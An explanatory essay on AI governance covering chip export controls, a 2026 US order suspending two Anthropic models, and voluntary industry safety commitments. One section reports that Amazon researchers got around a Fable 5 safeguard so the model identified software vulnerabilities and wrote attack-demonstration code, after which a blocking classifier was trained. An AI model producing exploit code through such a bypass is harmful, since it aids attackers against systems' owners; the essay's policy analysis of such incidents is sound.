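Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and software companies could export encryption easily only if they weakened it. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced an American version with 128-bit secret keys and an international one with only 40 secret bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke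 one in eight days with the computers available to him at work.

Many Americans ended up with the weak version too, because getting the strong one was a nuisance.

By 2000 the government had dropped most of the limits, after companies had complained for years that foreign rivals were selling strong encryption freely. But programmers left support for the weak keys in their software so that old and new programs could still communicate. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, in which someone who could intercept a connection tricked a browser and a website into using one of these weak keys. The attacker could then break the key within hours, for about $100 of rented computing. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the public site of the National Security Agency. Two months later researchers published Logjam, a similar flaw that also resulted from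 the export limits.

The controls almost certainly caused the weak versions, since Netscape was selling a strong one at home. The weakness outlasted the policy by 15 years and endangered the citizens the policy was meant to protect.

### Chips just under the limit

Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The original rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips.

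BIS measures a chip's performance by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the other limit. Nvidia cut that speed to 400, kept the processing power the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then reduced the data speed of the newer H100 to make the H800.

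A year later BIS stopped counting the connection speed, to keep companies from designing products that fell just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the package as closing loopholes. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a TPP of only 2,368 but faster memory than the H100, so it was poor for training large models but good for running finished ones. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States restricted it too, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

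Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 chips are clear examples of the third level of change, a product decision. The export rules certainly caused these changes, because Nvidia sold the original chips elsewhere. The changes made the chips slower in some respects but did not make the models trained on them safer.

The rules have changed direction several times since:

- December 2024: BIS restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese makers of AI chips need.
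- January 2025: President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule requires licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also covers the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: BIS requires licences for the H20. The government relents in July, but China then restricts imports of the chip itself.
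- January 2026: BIS moves from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad.

To get a licence under the January 2026 rule, exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough chips. The conditions concern supply and the risk of diversion, not how Chinese laboratories test their models. Reuters reports that officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though the chips may not have arrived.

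### Closing the rental market

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia. The November rule requires a licence when a data centre outside the restricted countries provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos.

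The rule applies even to chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator that starts renting them to restricted customers needs permission, even if it bought the chips legally. Operators that already had such customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

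Public embarrassment probably sped up the rule. It came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for diverting chips to China. Huang was back within two weeks, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. But officials had been arguing about restricting rentals since long before he resigned. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of a split within the government.

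WilmerHale also questions whether BIS had the authority. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It then supported a bill to give itself power over remote access. A data centre operator could reasonably ask in court why BIS needed the bill if it already had the power.

The rule has already affected business in Southeast Asia. *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in Mint, reports that the Malaysian arm of the data-centre company Damac gave up a $49 million land deal the day after the rule took effect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries in the region. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according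 to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

American AI companies may benefit most, because they are the most likely to replace the Chinese companies renting the chips, possibly at lower prices. People who worry about Chinese AI would consider this a success, but those who worry about frontier AI in general would not, because the chips would still be used to train models for other companies.

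By December 2026 Chinese companies still could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and could buy the H200 only if the seller had a licence. They were also losing much of the computing capacity they rented abroad. But Nanos and colleagues point out that they could still build data centres in the United States and use them from China. Congress was considering whether to require chips to report which country they were in. Nvidia had built software that could do this but opposed making it compulsory.

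### How short of computing power is China?

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China has ended up with about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including chips it makes itself, compared with 72 percent for the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

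Smuggling makes up for some of the shortage. To estimate how much, Epoch AI added up the chips reported smuggled in indictments and news stories, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the quantities they seemed to sell. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The range was wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected.

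The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the smuggled share of China's AI computing power for 2026 at 22 percent and the rented share at 24 percent, according to Mint. If both figures are right, nearly half came through routes that Washington either had banned or was about to restrict.

Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Part of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it goes first, and some of the servers contain no AI chips. Nanos and colleagues also sell data on the chip trade, so they have a commercial interest in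 calling smuggling "undeniable", though the figures are public.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is more explicit about the uncertainty. It describes its estimate as reliable only to within a factor of ten, and argues that without a credible figure for China's compute, any judgement of the controls rests on "hunches".

### Slowed down or sent elsewhere?

Supporters of export controls think the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that scale is an advantage in frontier AI because a laboratory with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. He estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

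American models' estimated lead of about six months is weak evidence for this view, because Chinese laboratories were also behind before October 2022 and nobody knows how far behind they would be now without the controls. Black-market prices are better evidence. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a laboratory with enough money for 10,000 chips at the normal price would get only 5,000 to 6,700. Few buyers would pay such a premium, or risk depending on smugglers, if they could easily get what they needed elsewhere.

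Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is more believable because admitting this does little to attract customers.

The opposing view is that the controls mainly redirected Chinese work. In 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had made for China with slower connections between them. Its engineers wrote special software to cope with the slow connections and set aside part of each chip just to move data, and the result was an efficient open-weight model. This is a change at the fourth level, in a research programme, and the export rule explains it unusually well because the engineers were working around the feature that Nvidia had weakened.

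In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that Chinese companies and officials care less about reaching human-level AI than about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into machines. He thinks the reasons include shortages of computing power and capital, as well as Beijing's priorities. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that efficient open models help Chinese factories use AI and collect data from it without the best chips. China could therefore gain an advantage in industry even if the controls on training worked perfectly.

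American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares the chip controls with those the United States and its allies used in the Cold War, which delayed adversaries from acquiring technology but didn't stop them. It also warns that the controls impose costs on American firms, which may also lose foreign customers.

Much of the disagreement over export controls is about which competition with China matters. In the competition to train the most capable model, more efficient training helps China less than it seems to, because DeepSeek published its methods and American laboratories can use them with far more chips. A shortage of training chips may hardly matter if the concern is which country has more robots working in factories. The controls have probably slowed Chinese work on the most capable models, by an amount nobody has measured, and pushed some of it towards efficiency. It is less certain that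 they created China's effort to build its own chips, since Beijing was already spending heavily on this well before 2022, but they did give Chinese laboratories a much better reason to buy those chips.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States used an export control against a particular frontier model, apparently for the first time, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

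On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order didn't cover Americans, and CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

Anthropic shut the models down for everyone anyway, so a rule about foreigners left Americans with a worse product, as had happened with Netscape's browser. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. An email address or a credit card doesn't show citizenship. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, so Anthropic may see only that a business in Ohio sent a request, not that one of its Indian employees typed it.

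The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence at that stage.

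Anthropic did not think the bypass was serious. It had reproduced the results with weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and considered the work routine for people who defend software. It argued that if every model with such a narrow flaw had to be withdrawn, no frontier company could release anything. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw. The government may have had other evidence, but it didn't publish any.

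Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

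Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quickly report serious bypasses of those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

### What the order caused

The order certainly caused the shutdown. Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but disabled the models the same evening, giving the order as its only reason. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had already resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. This is close to directly observing what the company would have done without the order.

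The order probably also led Anthropic to add the new classifier. Anthropic routinely updates its safeguards and might have fixed the bypass eventually. But it believed the behaviour was harmless and knew the fix would annoy customers who already found the model too cautious, so it had little reason to hurry except to get its product back.

The promises to the government are harder to attribute. Anthropic had shared models with officials for testing for nearly two years, and an executive order on advanced AI had come out ten days before the shutdown. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Bove notes, and investors would not want to buy shares in a developer whose products the government might switch off. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year.

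The public probably didn't become much safer. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic listed among the models able to find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 may refuse the request too, but an attacker could also have used a competitor's model. The order didn't cover other companies' models, though Anthropic had named several that could produce the same results. The benefit was larger if the government was right that the bypass exposed something worse, but outsiders can't check that claim.

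The more lasting effect may be on later releases. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that OpenAI had to let the government preview its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. It criticises such decisions as unpredictable and calls for companies to be told in advance what standard they have to meet. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

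| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Effective the same day, lifted after 18 days | Years of revisions, with the rental market open until November 2026 |
| Target | Two models from one company, and all foreign users | Chips above a performance limit, and mainly Chinese buyers |
| Legal process | A letter with no written evidence | Mostly published rules with a period for comments |
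| Highest level of change | A release decision, plus a new safeguard | Product decisions at Nvidia, research programmes in China |
| Main way around it | Use a comparable model | Smuggle, rent or redesign |

The legal processes overlap, because the government also used a letter to Nvidia to impose the H20 restriction in April 2025. The difference in speed matters more. An order can, within hours, stop a company from serving a model, because the model runs on computers the company controls, but Nvidia can't switch off a chip it has already sold. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the June order couldn't have recalled it either.

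### Drones for other people's wars

The United States also restricted exports of large armed drones, which mainly changed who supplied them. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries, members agree to refuse nearly all exports of systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The 1987 regime was meant for missiles, but large drones such as the American Reaper also met the definition. The United States turned down requests for armed drones from countries including Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

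China isn't a member, and both countries bought Chinese drones instead. According to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Al Jazeera in January 2023, China had delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had delivered 12, all to Britain and France. Chinese drones were also much cheaper, so American companies would not have won all of those sales under looser rules. But buyers that Washington had refused could not get American drones at any price.

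In 2020 the Trump administration loosened its interpretation of the regime for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour, partly because of the lost sales. By then the controls had helped a competitor build an export business, and there is no sign that they had made any drone safer or more restrained.

China has shown that a country can also apply this kind of pressure by cutting off components. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Sanctions are legally different from export licensing, but they stopped Chinese companies from selling Skydio its batteries. Skydio rationed batteries to one per drone and told customers it did not expect new suppliers until the following spring.

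## Do companies keep the safety promises they make to governments and to one another?

When Fable 5 came back on sale, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging bypasses, although no law required it to. The scale will become an industry norm if the four companies come to expect one another to use it. How long that norm lasts will depend on what happens to a company that ignores it.

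### How a practice spreads without a law

Frontier safety frameworks are probably the best example in AI. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, more than a year before California or the EU required anything similar. The companies were partly imitating one another, but the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit.

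Amodei describes a more deliberate method, a "race to the top", in which Anthropic tries to get companies to compete on safety. In a passage from his November essay that thezvi quotes, he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

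This is plausible because good researchers are scarce, but Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he names no practice in the passage that spread this way. thezvi also points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, which could mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

thezvi's more serious objection is that the race to the top also speeds up the capability race. Anthropic sets its example by building some of the most capable models, and each one gives competitors a reason to hurry. He considers Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify a faster race, and he argues that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei's argument for building AI, that staying out would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, doesn't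 show that Anthropic has to be first. A company with the second-best model might attract less attention from recruits and customers, but nobody has measured this.

Insurers can give companies a financial reason to follow a safety norm. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped fund the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, because they had to pay for fire damage. An insurer could charge an AI developer less for liability cover if it met a security standard. Pricing cover this way would be hard for the worst AI accidents, because no insurer has the records needed to estimate how likely they are.

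### Why each company keeps racing

Companies are most tempted to break a norm when keeping it would mean losing their lead. Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to delay a risky training run by six months. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A earns 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A earns 3 by racing and only 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had held back.

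A promise doesn't change these numbers. If A can't see what B is training, A knows that B can promise to hold back and then race in secret.

Now suppose that both companies agree to hold back, that an inspector catches a company that races with probability q, and that a company caught racing pays a penalty F. Racing then costs qF on average. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too when

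8 − qF < 6,

which means that qF must be more than 2. If B races, the condition is 3 − qF < 1, which gives the same answer. With a penalty of 5 billion dollars and a 60 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 3 billion:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Holding back is now the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. The agreement needs both the inspector and the penalty. The first table still applies if the inspector catches every breach but no penalty follows, or if the penalty is enormous but nobody can detect a breach.

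Inspection alone can be enough if the companies face the same choice every six months, because A can respond to a breach by racing from then on. B would gain 2 billion once and lose 3 billion in every later round. But this threat is weak if the winner of one round keeps the lead permanently, as some people expect once AI does most AI research.

The tables also leave out everyone except the two companies. If an accident would mostly hurt other people, the companies might earn more by racing than by holding back together, and would then have no reason to want an agreement.

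### What Responsible Care did for chemical plants

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without inspectors or real penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe; AI companies are now in much the same position.

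In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but chose how much and how, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. The association could expel members for persistent breaches, but expelled none in the programme's first decade.

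In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used official reports of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members to begin with, and they then improved more slowly. The second result is less certain, because when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, though members still did not improve faster. That check relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

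After 1990, mostly non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members carried on at their earlier pace. A trade association could still have claimed a great success, because emissions across the whole industry fell by almost half. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also think some companies joined for protection, because a member that had an accident could point to its good standing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that companies can free ride. The whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company can leave the effort to others.

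In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than similar plants outside the programme but had far fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. AI developers may likewise work harder to stop a model from damaging their own systems than to stop it from harming other people.

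In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside auditors to certify its members, who could no longer simply declare that they followed the codes. But the auditors certified management systems, meaning how a company set and pursued goals, and the company still chose the goals. King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether certification reduced emissions.

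They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect one another. The institute has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. So the nuclear industry had both inspections and a credible penalty, which came from the government.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

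In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point for each indicator they found enough evidence the company had met. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76 percent of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

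| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies scored 53 percent on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

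A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only one commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such products got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

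The study measures what companies disclose better than it measures whether the commitments changed their behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely due to the first group's existing practices matching the commitments than to greater effort. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models.

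### What happened to the Seoul promises

Companies made more specific commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later four more, each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

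Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 had missed the deadline. xAI published a draft on time and promised a revision within three months, but took about six months to publish it.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the quality of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that copied the best parts of every framework would have scored only 52 percent.

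Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments required companies to be open about how they carried them out but set no deadline for a report on each model, so both sides could defend their reading, and no one was responsible for deciding which was right.

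The companies' hardest promise, to abandon any model they could not make safe, remains largely untested. Each company sets its own risk threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The company replaced that framework on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new framework relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

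Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone. He fears the outcome in the first payoff table where his company earns 1 and the other earns 8. He also argues that stopping would be bad for safety, because careless companies would build the strongest models if the careful ones stopped.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when a company stands to lose by pausing. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting, so it hardly needs a pledge. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried about losing the fixed thresholds that could have set off an alarm, because the danger might then grow gradually with no obvious moment to stop.

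The old promise was weaker than it sounded, however, because a 2024 footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic also did more than its new policy required when it chose to delay its next training run in November 2026, so the written policy was a poor guide to what the company would do that year. But outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise if it chose differently next time.

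In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about competitors, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Holding back only as long as rivals do is a sensible strategy for the repeated game above, and it may discourage the first breach. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing how the rival works internally. If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their standards. It would be safer for an outside body to decide when a rival had broken the norm, but no such body exists.

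### The accord and the missing referee

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and assign an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed.

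The signatories of Trump's "super intelligence" accord came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by calling for an outside check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The accord provides no penalty if the auditor finds that a safeguard has failed.

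Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he instead put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). In November, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers were still doing much of the safety testing themselves.

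The industry might set up its own body to check whether companies keep their promises. In a July essay, Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that the essay started discussions among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three companies were already talking before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

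Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, so the companies went ahead with plans for their own standards body. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* adds that the companies had not decided whether the body should test models itself. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running it. In late September they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

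US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. By contrast, nobody has said what the new authority could do to a company that failed its tests, and a company that disliked its rules could presumably leave. Competition law may also limit the penalties rivals can impose on one another, as King and Lenox note of trade associations in general. Even Amodei, in the essay thezvi quotes, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

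Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them, and the company being tested would worry about revealing its secrets.

Meanwhile, the number of promises grew. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and the leaders of six countries backed a "Paris call" for independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for developers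 on 4 December, with King Charles and several AI companies present. The principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", a standard any company can already claim to meet.

### How robot standards acquired teeth

Companies find it much harder to ignore ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's voluntary safety standard for industrial robots. A 2016 supplement, ISO/TS 15066, limited how hard a robot working beside people may press on each part of the body. The limit is 140 newtons for a hand (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) and 65 newtons for the face (roughly 6.6 kilograms). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated this material.

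Companies aren't legally required to follow an ISO standard just because it exists, so much of the pressure to comply comes from buyers. A car factory can write ISO 10218 into its purchase contract, measure the robot's grip force with a gauge, and refuse delivery if it is too high. The maker then loses the sale, which is a more certain penalty than any in the accord.

Regulators give industry standards more force without writing the technical details themselves. In the EU, a maker that follows a standard officially recognised under the machinery rules can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers. It may use another method, but must then prove that the method is good enough. American safety inspectors can use an industry standard as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard. A maker that wants to sell in both markets will usually find it cheapest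 to design the robot to the standard from the start, so the standard affects the product as well as the company's policy.

This works partly because engineers know how to measure force. Buyers can't measure whether a model will deceive its developer, so an AI standard would have to begin with things people can already check, such as who can copy a model's weights or how quickly a company reports an incident. Companies also help write ISO standards and may push for limits that are easy to meet, but their customers and national safety bodies take part too. The proposed AI authority, by contrast, would start with three developers.

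Robot standards also have a gap for machines that must balance actively. An ordinary factory robot can usually be made safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid that loses power while standing may fall on someone. In 2025 an ISO group that included engineers from Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for these robots. Agility's humanoid, Digit, was already moving boxes in warehouses, but it worked in areas closed to people, partly because its buyers had no agreed test for deciding whether it could work near their staff.
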